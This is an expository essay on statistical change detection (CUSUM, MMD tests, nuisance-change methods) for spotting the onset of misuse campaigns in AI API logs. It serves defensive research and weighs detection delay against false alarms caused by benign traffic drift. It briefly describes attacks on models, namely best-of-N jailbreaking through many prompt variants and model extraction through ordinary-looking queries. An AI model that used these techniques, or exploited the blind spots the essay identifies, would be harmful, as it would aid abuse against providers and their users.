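# Learning from labelled incidents to detect the start of misuse campaigns in AI API traffic

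## API traffic, misuse campaigns and change detection

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive its reply. The providers log this traffic, partly to catch customers who use the models for fraud, hacking or other harm. They do much of this detection with classifiers, programs that score a single request or reply for signs of misuse. But some misuse is part of a misuse campaign, a sustained effort by one actor or group to use a model for harm, over many requests and often several accounts. A provider that noticed a campaign soon after it began could cut it short.

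A change detector reads data as they arrive and raises an alarm when they stop resembling earlier data. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace change detection, a branch of statistics, to the factory quality control of the 1920s and 1930s. Applying it to API traffic is difficult because the traffic changes constantly for reasons unrelated to harm. One possible remedy is to train the detector on labelled examples of past campaigns, so that it responds only to similar changes. However, providers have few such examples, the dates are rough, and all of the examples come from campaigns that somebody caught.

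### What a provider logs

According to OpenAI's API documentation, the company's abuse monitoring logs may contain customers' prompts, the model's responses, and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. OpenAI separately collects "system data", which includes account information, usage statistics and billing records. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published a year of records from a platform that hosts thousands of models, which give a fair idea of the routine part of a log. Each record has a request number, an anonymised user number, the model, the part of the API called, the start and finish times, and the numbers of input and output tokens (word fragments). The published records include neither the text nor any classifier flags.

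An "observation" in the stream can therefore be a row of times and counts, a classifier's score for one request, the text of a request turned into numbers, or a summary of everything an account did in an hour.

By default, AI providers delete most API text within two months. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a standard limit of 30 days for API inputs and outputs, with an exception for material needed to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI's default is also up to 30 days, with similar exceptions, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives 55 days. Some logs are also incomplete from the start. For most OpenAI models on Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits retention to traffic that a classifier has flagged. Providers have traditionally kept no text from customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. These limits can make it harder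 to learn from past incidents. A detector needs harmless traffic from the weeks before a campaign to learn what normal use looks like, but that traffic may be gone by the time an investigator has pieced the campaign together.

### From a harmful request to a campaign

A reviewer can often judge a single harmful request from its text alone, but a misuse campaign may contain no single request that reveals it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. A reviewer can see this repetition only by looking at the requests together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives two more examples, coordination across accounts and threats disguised as routine research.

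Both companies have changed their data rules for this reason. Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable models since June 2026, with later exceptions for some customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative in which the customer stores the data and automated systems analyse a rolling window of it. OpenAI is building a comparable system. Campaigns can outlast a short window. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an attacker used a single stolen API key for roughly three weeks.

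Microsoft's abuse monitoring for its Azure OpenAI service, as the company described it in 2025, has two stages. Classifiers first flag individual prompts and responses. The system then scores each customer on the frequency and severity of the flags and on signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to break the model's safeguards, before automated or human reviewers look at the case. This works well for a customer who is persistently and visibly abusive. It is weaker against a campaign whose requests each pass the classifiers, or one that spreads a few flags over many customers. A change detector addresses a somewhat different problem, which is to estimate when the traffic changed.

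### Shift, drift and onset

Statisticians describe a stream by its distribution, meaning how often each kind of observation occurs. A distribution shift is any change in that distribution. Benign drift is distribution shift with harmless causes, such as new customers, new features or the working week. The onset of a campaign is when it first appears in the logged traffic, which may be well after the actor started planning. A quiescent period is a stretch of the stream with no event of interest under way, though the traffic may still change during it.

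Nixon and colleagues studied a year of traffic, from April 2025 to April 2026, containing 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users. Daily volume rose through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and autumn, and then fell. The number of models in use each day rose from fewer than 100 to more than 400 before settling at a lower level. Over the year, requests grew longer and replies grew shorter. Traffic followed daily and weekly cycles throughout.

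Traffic also changes over much shorter periods. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ServeGen*, examined billions of requests to Alibaba's cloud service and found that the average length of a request could vary by a factor of 1.63 within one day. For one model, requests grew 13% longer between midnight and the afternoon, while replies became 18% shorter. In one workload, 29 of 2,412 customers accounted for 90% of the requests, and ordinary fluctuations in how much the largest customers sent explained most of the shifts in the overall workload. A single large customer's batch job can therefore change the totals far more than a campaign run from a handful of small accounts.

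### A detector with two windows

*Targeted Event Detection* (Stuetzle, Percival and Marzban, 2010) describes the simplest kind of change detector. At each time T, it compares the latest C observations, called the current window, with the R observations just before them, called the reference window. A statistical test summarises the difference between the two windows as a single number. The sequence of these numbers over time is the detection stream, and the detector raises an alarm whenever the stream exceeds a threshold τ. The value of the stream at time T may depend only on data up to T, because later data are not yet available when the detector must decide whether to raise an alarm.

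Suppose the observations are the hourly share of requests that a classifier flags, with C = 24 and R = 168, so the detector compares the last day with the week before it. If the share averaged 0.5% over the last day and 0.2% over the week before, and the test is a plain difference of averages, the detection stream is at 0.3 percentage points. If τ is 0.25, the detector raises an alarm. A campaign could have caused the increase, but a new customer that runs a forum for crime novelists could just as easily have caused it, and the detection stream would have the same value in both cases.

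Scoring a detector requires a stretch of data with marked events. Stuetzle and colleagues count an event as detected if the detection stream exceeds the threshold τ at least once within a tolerance window of fixed length W after the onset. The hit rate is the share of events detected. The false alarm rate is the share of quiescent time in which the detection stream is above the threshold. Lowering τ can raise both rates and never reduces either, so a hit rate means little without the false alarm rate.

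A hit rate means little without W, the length of the tolerance window. As a baseline, Stuetzle and colleagues use a "monkey" that ignores the data and raises an alarm at random with probability α at each step. Its false alarm rate is α, and its hit rate is 1 − (1 − α)^W, which is 64% when α is 5% and W is 20 steps. Under those conditions, a detector that caught 64% of campaigns at a 5% false alarm rate would do no better than random alarms.

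Two further measures are times rather than shares. The average run length is the mean time to an alarm when no critical change (one that should raise an alarm) has happened. Detection delay is the time from onset to the first alarm. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) and some other work use "false alarm rate" for the reciprocal of the average run length, which differs from the share of quiescent time. Ten one-hour false alarms take up the same share of quiescent time as a single ten-hour false alarm, but the staff who answer alarms would much prefer the single one.

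### CUSUM

The two-window detector forgets everything older than its windows, and somebody has to choose their lengths. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in the 1950s, needs no windows. It does need two distributions. Call f the distribution of observations before the change and g the distribution after it. The rule starts at S(0) = 0 and updates with each new observation x:

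S(t+1) = max(S(t) + log g(x)/f(x), 0)

S triggers an alarm when it exceeds a threshold b. If x is more typical of g than of f, the ratio is above one, its logarithm is positive and S rises. If x is more typical of f, S falls, but never below zero. Before the change, the steps are negative on average, so S stays near zero with occasional small rises. After the change, they are positive on average and S climbs. The floor at zero keeps S from falling far below zero during a long quiet period, which would delay the alarm when a campaign later began.

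How fast S climbs depends on D(g||f), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average of log g(x)/f(x) over observations drawn from g, or in plain terms the average amount of evidence that one post-change observation supplies. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they come apart. Two results follow for independent observations:

- The average run length is at least e^b.
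- The detection delay is about b/D(g||f), since S has to cover a height of b in steps that average D.

The average run length grows exponentially with the threshold b, while the delay grows only in proportion to it, so false alarms can be made much rarer with little added delay. Halme and Koivunen work through a case in which the mean of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) signal with variance 1 moves from 0 to 0.5, so D is 0.5²/2 = 0.125. To guarantee an average run length of 1,000 observations, b must be about 6.9, and the delay formula gives about 55 observations. Raising the guarantee to a million makes false alarms a thousand times rarer, but it takes a b of 13.8 and only doubles the delay, to about 110. Their simulations also show delay rising linearly with the logarithm of the run length.

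Smaller changes take much longer to detect, however. If the average moves only to 0.1, a fifth as far, D falls to 0.005 and the delay at b = 6.9 is nearly 1,400 observations, 25 times as long. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a shift of this size, and it is not visible to the eye.

Gary Lorden and George Moustakides proved that, for a given average run length, no rule has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. In theory, a provider that applied it to each of the 6.12 billion requests in Nixon and colleagues' year, one at a time, could limit false alarms to about one a year with a threshold of 22.5.

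The proof assumes that observations are independent and that f and g are known and fixed. None of this holds for API traffic, because requests from one customer resemble each other, nobody knows g in advance, and f drifts. Drift is the most serious problem. Suppose harmless traffic moves from f to a new distribution h. The average step of S is then D(h||f) − D(h||g), which is positive whenever the new harmless traffic looks more like the campaign than like the old harmless traffic. In that case S climbs steadily, as it would in a real campaign, and the e^b guarantee no longer holds. Raising the threshold b then delays the false alarm only in proportion to b.

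### The proposal and its premises

Stuetzle and colleagues trace the underlying weakness to equating "change" with "onset of event". They propose a targeted detector, which is trained on data in which events of interest are marked. A classifier learns from these data to give high scores to observations from events, and the detector watches for a rise in the scores. An untargeted detector, built without such examples, relies only on its designer's guess about which changes matter. Their examples of data streams were patients in intensive care, video images and pharmacy sales. For an AI provider, the stream would be the API log and the marked events would be past misuse campaigns. This would work only if five conditions hold.

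1. *An onset changes the logged stream.* If a campaign's requests match ordinary traffic in everything the provider records, D is zero and no detector will find it, however well trained.

2. *A detector can tell that change from benign drift.* Real but harmless changes, or nuisance changes, must differ from onsets in some way that the log captures.

3. *Investigators can mark past onsets accurately enough.* The training method needs a label for every observation, event or quiescent. An onset dated a week late puts a week of the campaign among the examples of normal traffic, and it is the very week the detector most needs to recognise.

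4. *Marked incidents resemble unmarked and future ones.* There is some reason for doubt here already. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they are not typical misuse. Its internal files are presumably broader, but they too contain only what the company caught.

5. *The few incidents available are enough to measure the result.* Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of its bans for which it had enough detail. That sounds like plenty. But the hit rate counts events, and since one campaign can run through many accounts, 832 accounts may amount to far fewer onsets.

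## Detectors that alarm on any shift in traffic

Instead of learning from past campaigns, a detector can learn only what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm whenever new traffic differs from it. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) presents an untargeted detector of this kind for language model APIs. In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries and training a second model on the answers. Each query can look ordinary, such as a sentence from Wikipedia or a medical question, so the attack is detectable only when the queries are examined together.

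### How the detector works

An encoder, a small language model, first turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The detector then compares a window of 1,500 incoming queries with batches of 1,500 drawn from a pool of past benign queries. It uses only the text of the queries, not their times, the accounts that sent them or the replies they received.

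The comparison relies on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that measures how far apart two distributions are. For a batch of embeddings x₁, …, xₘ and another y₁, …, yₙ, the estimate of its square is:

MMD² = 1/(m(m−1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) · Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here k is a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two embeddings. Liu and colleagues use exp(−‖x−y‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls. They average the kernel over four widths, from half to four times the median distance between benign queries.

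The first two terms are the average similarity between queries within each batch, and the third is twice the average similarity across the batches. If the average similarity is 0.6 both within each batch and across the batches, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0. If the average similarity across the batches is only 0.5, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2.

Whether these detectors alarm depends on the encoder as well as the traffic. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that such tests can give different results on the same samples if the representation changes. When Liu and colleagues tried five encoders, detection in their hardest setting ranged from 52% to 72%.

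They set the threshold without attack data, at the 95th percentile of MMD² across 1,000 pairs of benign batches. About 5% of benign windows should exceed it, and 5.3% did when each window was compared with a single reference batch. The detector instead averages each incoming window's MMD² over 20 reference batches. This lowers false positives to 0.3%, because the averaged score varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

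### Results

The study used fourteen pairs of query sets, each with one set from an attacker and one from a normal user. The attacks used four published extraction methods. The normal queries included film reviews, news articles, reading-comprehension questions and medical questions to a chatbot. For each pair, 80% of the normal queries formed the reference pool and the other 20% were the benign test traffic. Liu and colleagues tested 50 windows of each type and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

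The detector raised an alarm on 0.3% of benign windows, or about six out of 2,100. It flagged every window in which attacks made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the queries. It flagged 93.7% of windows when the attack share was 10%, and 59.0% when it was 5%.

Six other detectors, which Liu and colleagues adapted to the same task, had false positive rates between 7.3% and 16.8%. The one that came closest to MMD used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a query lies from the centre of the benign queries, allowing for their spread. It caught more of the 5% windows (70.5%) but flagged 14.2% of benign ones. A fairer comparison would have set all the detectors to the same false positive rate. MMD would probably still have done best, since on five of the pairs a looser threshold raised its detection rate on the 5% windows from 74.4% to 83.6%, with only 1.6% false positives.

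Detection falls so steeply between attack shares of 10% and 5% because halving the share cuts the expected signal to a quarter. If attacks make up a share ρ of a window, the expected MMD² between that window and benign traffic is ρ² times its value for a window made up entirely of attacks. A larger window helps because the random variation in MMD² shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the window's size. On the same five pairs, the detector caught 1.2% of windows with a 5% attack share when each window held 100 queries, and 74.4% when each held 1,500. By this reasoning, a campaign that made up 1% of the traffic would need a window of about 37,500 queries to stand out as clearly as a 5% share does in 1,500.

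### When the reference pool contains attacks

A provider can never be sure that its past traffic was free of attacks. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of such contamination by adding attack queries to the reference pool and setting the threshold again. The table gives the share of windows that then raised an alarm.

| Attack share of reference pool | Benign windows | Windows with 5% attacks | Windows with 10% attacks |
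|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The expected signal is proportional to (ρ − c)², the squared gap between the window's attack share ρ and the pool's attack share c. The results fit this closely. The detector raises an alarm on 57% to 63% of windows when the gap is five percentage points in either direction, on 90% to 94% when it is ten points, and on about 1% or less when there is no gap.

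Suppose an undetected campaign makes up 5% of the traffic from which a provider draws its reference pool. The detector will almost never react to the campaign while it continues at that level, and will raise repeated alarms once it stops. An untargeted detector needs no examples of attacks, but someone has to confirm that its reference traffic is normal, which is also a kind of labelling.

### What the test left open

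Liu and colleagues drew their benign test windows at random from the same datasets as the reference pool, so the two differed only by chance. The 0.3% figure therefore measures false alarms in traffic that does not drift. They acknowledge that drift could make a fixed pool or threshold stale, and recommend regular recalibration, but they did not test the effect of drift or whether recalibration corrects it. No window contained an onset, so the study does not measure detection delay.

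Even the figure for steady traffic is less certain than it would be with 2,100 separate windows, because many of the windows must share queries. Fifty separate test windows would need 75,000 benign queries, and most of these datasets have fewer.

Another difficulty is that attack and benign queries often came from different sources. In one pair, the normal user sent IMDB film reviews and the attacker sent text derived from Wikipedia. The detector caught every attack window, even at a 5% share, but a harmless customer who began summarising encyclopaedia articles might have set it off just as reliably. In another pair, both sides used questions from the same reading-comprehension dataset, but the attacker wrapped them in a template. Detection was again 100%, presumably because the detector picked up the template, and ordinary businesses use templates too.

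Detection was much weaker when the attack and normal queries came from similar sources. In two of the pairs, the attack queries were based on Wikipedia and the normal queries came from datasets that also draw on Wikipedia. At a 5% attack share, the detector flagged only 4% of windows in each pair, and at 10% it flagged 61% and 51%. When the attacker sent random words and the normal queries stayed the same, it flagged 86% and 91% at the 5% share. In the most realistic pair for a general-purpose API, both the attack and normal queries were medical questions. The detector flagged 47% of windows at a 5% share, with wide variation between seeds, and 100% at 10%.

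The study does not test the detector on benign traffic that differs from the reference, but the formula strongly suggests that such traffic could also raise alarms. If a new type of harmless query takes over a share ρ of the traffic, MMD² again grows with ρ², and it does not depend on whether the new queries are harmful. A harmless customer who sends 10% of the queries, and whose text is as unusual as the attackers', should raise an alarm about nine times in ten.

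Such results can also fail to carry over to new data. PRADA, one of the six rival detectors, originally caught every attack on image classifiers with no false positives. When Liu and colleagues applied its original procedure to text queries, it raised alarms on 51.6% of benign streams and 49.0% of attack streams.

### How fast harmless traffic changes

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures how much real prompts differ from each other. It uses WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. The medical questions in Liu and colleagues' study came from the same collection. The paper's main measure, MAUVE, scores the similarity of two sets of texts from 0 to 1.

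Random samples of the prompts scored 0.96 against each other, and Liu and colleagues measured false positives under roughly these conditions. Prompts from earlier and later periods averaged only 0.54, and the score tended to fall as the time gap grew. Groups of users who differed in when they joined and how much they used the service scored 0.61. Prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, scored 0.05, even though all were in English. Geography would matter to a provider that opened in a new country or whose traffic moved between time zones during the day.

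The prompts date from 2023 and 2024 and came through a free chatbot, so the figures may not hold for a commercial API today. The size of the change also depends on the measure. A score based on overlapping words fell only from 0.57 for random samples to 0.49 between user groups. Still, a detector calibrated on random samples seems unlikely to keep the same false positive rate when traffic changes this much.

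Recent figures from AI services point to at least five sources of benign drift: the calendar, new customers, new uses, new models and changes in volume from large customers.

The most regular changes in traffic follow the calendar. In the June edition of its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations in its chat and Cowork products on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. API traffic had a similar pattern, with less personal use overall. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply two days later.

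New customers bring different requests. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on the Claude website and app, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%, according to the March edition of Anthropic's index (2026). School holidays explain part of the fall. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports a drop of 12 percentage points in countries where students were on a break and 5 points elsewhere. The other main cause was an influx of more casual users, many of them during an advertising campaign around the Super Bowl.

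Anthropic found that the share of its API traffic used for automated trading and market monitoring at least doubled over the same three months, as did the share used for automated sales outreach, including drafting cold emails. The growth in sales outreach makes misuse harder to detect, because a phishing campaign would also produce a rise in automated emails to strangers.

A new model can attract traffic within weeks. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models, Chinese models with downloadable weights grew from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the leading models also changed within the year, and the median reply shortened from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100. Liu and colleagues' detector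 would miss the shorter replies because it uses only queries, but a detector that used token counts would pick them up.

In Xiang and colleagues' data, the average request to one model became shorter between midnight and morning because one large customer, whose requests were always short, sent more of them during those hours. Nixon and colleagues found that many users of one model became active at about the same time, in the middle of a month. They suggest that the accounts may have been related, perhaps set up to split traffic and stay under the platform's usage limits. Such activity may be harmless, but it looks much like a misuse campaign run through many accounts.

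A provider can allow for some harmless shifts by comparing each Saturday with earlier Saturdays, or by expecting tax questions in April, but a customer or product that did not exist last month has no history to compare against. The provider could update the reference pool continually so that new harmless traffic soon counted as normal, but a campaign that lasted for weeks would also come to count as normal. Faster updates would reduce false alarms from drift but leave less time to catch the campaign.

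These problems matter more when there are many windows to test. Nixon and colleagues' platform handled nearly 17 million requests a day, or about 11,000 windows of 1,500 requests. A false positive rate of 0.3% would produce more than 30 false alarms a day, even without drift.

### The case for untargeted detection

An untargeted detector can run before anyone has investigated an incident. As Liu and colleagues point out, a defender usually has plenty of past benign traffic but no labelled attacks and no access to the attacker's method of generating queries. Not needing labelled incidents matters most for a new service, or for a rare type of misuse that a provider has seen only once or twice. The detector is also fast, and in a timing test the whole procedure took about 1.3 seconds per window.

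The stronger argument for alarming on any shift is that it can catch new kinds of misuse. A targeted detector learns from campaigns that investigators have already found, and it may miss one that looks different. Liu and colleagues' detector had no examples of any of the four extraction methods, yet for all four it caught every window that contained only attack traffic. Seegmiller and Preum similarly argue for measuring shift without labels, because classifiers can track known properties of prompts, such as topic or toxicity, but prompts may change in ways that nobody thought to label.

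These detectors can catch new misuse only if it changes what they measure by more than the harmless changes happening at the same time. Measuring their hit rate still requires labelled attacks. An alarm identifies only an unusual window of 1,500 queries, so an investigator still has to find out which queries caused it and whether they matter.

Untargeted detection therefore seems most promising where normal use is narrow and stable. Many of the normal users in Liu and colleagues' study sent only film reviews or only questions of one type. Some customers of large APIs may be similar. Xiang and colleagues found that the largest customers of one model changed little over 48 hours except in how many requests they sent. A detector monitoring one such customer would face much less drift than one monitoring a whole general-purpose API, but it could miss a campaign spread over many accounts.

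## Telling harmful changes from benign ones

To reduce false alarms, a provider has to specify which changes matter. It can describe the harmless changes in advance so that the detector can allow for them, or it can ignore the form of the change and measure harm directly. Statisticians have developed both kinds of method, mostly for machinery and deployed classifiers.

### A harmless customer that looks like a campaign

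Suppose a misuse classifier flags 1% of requests in normal traffic. A harmless new customer, such as the crime novelists' forum, raises the rate to 3%. A campaign alone raises it to 5%, and the two together raise it to 7%. These rates are invented, and the example treats requests as independent.

A CUSUM that compares 5% with 1% adds log(0.05/0.01) = 1.609 to its total for each flagged request and log(0.95/0.99) = −0.0412 for each unflagged one. If the current flag rate is p, the average step is 1.609p − 0.0412(1 − p). During a campaign, for example, it is 0.0805 − 0.0392 = 0.0413. Dividing the threshold b by the average step gives the approximate number of requests before an alarm. With b = 13.8, the results are:

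| State of the traffic | Flag rate | Average step | Requests before an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | −0.0247 | about a million or more |
| New customer | 3% | +0.0083 | 1,670 |
| Campaign | 5% | +0.0413 | 335 |
| Campaign and new customer | 7% | +0.0743 | 185 |

The CUSUM detects the campaign after about 335 requests, but it also raises an alarm on the new customer after about 1,670. Doubling the threshold would delay the false alarm to about 3,330 requests, but it would also delay detection of the campaign to about 670. These figures are approximate because they ignore random variation and because the last flagged request can push the total well past the threshold.

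### Allowing for the nuisance change

*Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (Lau and Tay, 2019) describes this situation with four distributions. Observations follow f in normal conditions, f_n after a nuisance change, g after a critical change and g_n after both. The detector's designer knows all four distributions but not when either change will happen. The changes can happen in either order, and either may never happen. In the flag-rate example, the four distributions have flag rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 7%.

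At each time t, their detector considers every recent time k at which a critical change might have begun, and computes a ratio:

Λ(k, t) = max{g(xₖ)⋯g(xₜ), g_n(xₖ)⋯g_n(xₜ)} / maxⱼ{f(xₖ)⋯f(xⱼ₋₁) · f_n(xⱼ)⋯f_n(xₜ)}

The numerator is the probability of the data since k if a campaign has been running the whole time, with or without the new customer, whichever fits better. The denominator is the probability of the same data under the best-fitting harmless explanation, in which the new customer arrived at some time j or not at all. The detector raises an alarm when the largest value of log Λ exceeds b.

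If the flag rate rises to 3%, the ratio stays low because the denominator can explain the rise as the new customer arriving at that moment. The ratio grows only when the data fit a campaign better than they fit any mixture of normal traffic and the new customer.

Lau and Tay prove that the average run length is at least e^b/2, whenever the nuisance change happens. For large b, the worst-case delay is at most about b/I, where I is the smallest of four Kullback–Leibler divergences. Each of these measures the evidence that one request supplies for a campaign over a harmless state:

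| Comparison | Divergence | 13.8 divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign against normal traffic, D(g‖f) | 0.0413 | 335 |
| Campaign against new customer, D(g‖f_n) | 0.00575 | 2,400 |
| Both against normal traffic, D(g_n‖f) | 0.0781 | 175 |
| Both against new customer, D(g_n‖f_n) | 0.0201 | 685 |

The smallest divergence is D(g‖f_n) = 0.05·log(0.05/0.03) + 0.95·log(0.95/0.97) = 0.02554 − 0.01979 = 0.00575, which gives a worst-case delay of about 2,400 requests. Allowing for the new customer makes detection about seven times slower, because a 5% flag rate is much easier to distinguish from 1% than from 3%. In a stream of 1,000 requests a day, the delay grows from eight hours to nearly two and a half days. The average run length that Lau and Tay guarantee is also half CUSUM's at the same threshold. Restoring it to a million requests would take a threshold of about 14.5, which would increase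 the delay to about 2,500 requests.

For large thresholds, no other method has a shorter worst-case delay, provided that D(g‖f_n) is not the smallest of the four divergences. In the flag-rate example it is the smallest, so the bound on the delay still holds but the proof of optimality does not. Lau and Tay show that the condition holds when the nuisance change shifts the mean of a Gaussian signal and the critical change alters its variance. For a provider, this suggests looking for measurements that harmless customers and campaigns affect differently, because changing the threshold does not make a 5% flag rate any less similar to a 3% one.

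### Separate detectors in two stages

A simpler design runs separate CUSUMs for the nuisance change and the critical change. If a critical-change CUSUM crosses its threshold first, the detector raises an alarm. If the nuisance CUSUM crosses first, the detector moves to a second stage, in which a new CUSUM compares g_n with f_n. However, a mistake in the first stage carries over into the second.

In the flag-rate example, the CUSUM that compares 5% with 1% needs about 335 requests to reach 13.8 during a campaign, and the nuisance CUSUM, which compares 3% with 1%, needs about 390. These are close enough that random variation would often determine which got there first. If the nuisance CUSUM did, the second stage would compare 7% with 3% while the actual rate was 5%. Its average step would be only 0.0024, so an alarm would take about 5,850 more requests. If the campaign had raised the rate to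 only 4.5%, the average step would be negative and the detector might miss the campaign.

Lau and Tay compared the two designs on 4,096 artificial series of 65,536 observations each. The critical change raised the signal's average from 0 to 0.5, and the nuisance change doubled its variance. With thresholds set so that false alarms were rare, their method had a shorter average delay than the two-stage design. It also did better in simulations where D(g‖f_n) was the smallest divergence, especially when the critical change came first.

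Lau and Tay then tested both designs on vibration recordings from an electric motor, taken at 12,000 readings a second. The critical change was from a normal bearing to a faulty one, and the nuisance change was an increase in load from one horsepower to two. They estimated each of the four distributions from 12,000 readings taken in the corresponding condition. Recordings of bearings failing during operation are hard to obtain, so they spliced together recordings of normal and faulty bearings to make 1,000 test signals for each order in which the two changes could occur.

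Their method was faster by only one to four readings, or at most a third of a millisecond. The faulty bearing vibrated so differently from the healthy one that every method detected it almost at once. Lau and Tay suggest using a simpler method in such cases if computing power is limited. The experiment confirms that the method can ignore a real nuisance change, but it provides little evidence about difficult cases like the flag-rate example. The experiment also relied on thousands of readings from a faulty bearing under both loads. For a provider, the equivalent would be ample traffic from campaigns, both with and without the new customer.

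### When one CUSUM is enough

*Quickest Change Detection with Confusing Change* (Chen, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies a simpler problem in which only one change occurs, either a critical change or a harmless "confusing" change that a detector might mistake for a critical one. The paper works out when an ordinary CUSUM can separate the two and proposes a procedure for when it cannot.

An ordinary CUSUM comparing g with f is enough if its average step is zero or negative after the harmless change. In the flag-rate example, this would hold if the new customer raised the rate to less than about 2.5%, but it does not hold at 3%.

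The next option is a CUSUM comparing g with f_n, here 5% with 3%. Its average step is negative both in normal traffic (−0.0155) and after the new customer arrives, so it seldom raises a false alarm in either state. It detects the campaign after about 2,400 requests, which is the same worst-case delay as Lau and Tay's method, and the calculation is much simpler. Lau and Tay's method would still be somewhat faster when the campaign and the new customer are both present, taking about 685 requests compared with about 840 for the CUSUM.

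Neither CUSUM works in the hard cases, such as when the new customer raises the flag rate to 5% and the campaign raises it only to 3%. A CUSUM comparing 3% with 1% would raise an alarm on the customer after about 390 requests, but on the campaign only after about 1,050. A CUSUM comparing 3% with 5% would not raise an alarm on the customer, but normal traffic would set it off after about 890 requests, because 1% is closer to 3% than to 5%. This case seems quite likely in practice, since a large harmless customer can easily affect the traffic more than a small campaign.

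Requiring both CUSUMs to be above their thresholds does not solve the problem. The CUSUM comparing 3% with 5% climbs throughout normal traffic, so it may already be far above its threshold when the new customer arrives. A false alarm then follows as soon as the other CUSUM crosses its threshold.

Chen and colleagues' solution, S-CuSum, runs the two in succession, starting the CUSUM that compares g with f_n only after the one that compares g with f has crossed its threshold. A faster version, J-CuSum, runs both at once. To keep the g-against-f_n total from building up during normal traffic, it resets that total to zero whenever the other total returns to zero.

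With both thresholds set to log γ, the average run length is at least γ both in normal traffic and after a confusing change. For large γ, the delay is at most about log γ/D(g‖f) + log γ/D(g‖f_n). Chen and colleagues prove that no procedure with the same protection against false alarms can have a worst-case delay much below log γ divided by the smaller of the two divergences, so the delay of their procedures is at most about twice the best possible.

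For the 3% campaign and a γ of a million, the lower bound is about 2,830 requests, and the upper bound is about 1,050 + 2,830 = 3,880. Both versions have the same proven upper bound, but J-CuSum was faster in all the simulations.

These guarantees do not cover a campaign that begins after a harmless customer has already arrived, which would be common on a busy API. Lau and Tay's model covers this case, but only for one kind of nuisance change, and API traffic has many. A designer could add more harmless states to the denominator of their ratio, but each addition can only lower the ratio, so detection would come later or at the same time.

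Both methods also require the distributions in advance. Lau and Tay have a version for critical changes of unknown size, but it was slower in simulations and still requires f and f_n. Labelled incidents could be used to estimate g, but not the traffic from a harmless product that does not exist yet.

### Defining harm as a rise in risk

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) defines a change as harmful if it raises the risk by more than a chosen tolerance. The risk is the average loss, where each observation's loss is a bounded number that measures how bad the outcome was. For a classifier, the loss could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes the risk the error rate. Any other change is benign, however much the data have shifted, so the method doesn't require a description of the harmless changes.

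Before deployment, they estimate the normal risk from labelled data and calculate an upper confidence bound, U, on it. During operation, they use new labels to update a lower confidence bound, L, on the average risk since monitoring began. The test raises an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance. For example, if U is 3% and the tolerance is two percentage points, it raises an alarm when L passes 5%.

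The bound L has to remain valid however often it is checked. An ordinary 90% confidence bound has a 10% chance of being wrong at any one check, and the chance that it is wrong at least once is much larger over many checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. If the risk never exceeds the tolerance, the probability that their test ever raises a false alarm is at most a chosen value δ. This guarantee covers any kind of benign drift, including kinds that nobody anticipated.

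In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance, though this was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. In another experiment, they added fog to photographs, and only the heaviest fog was consistently harmful. An untargeted detector could well have raised an alarm on all of these changes.

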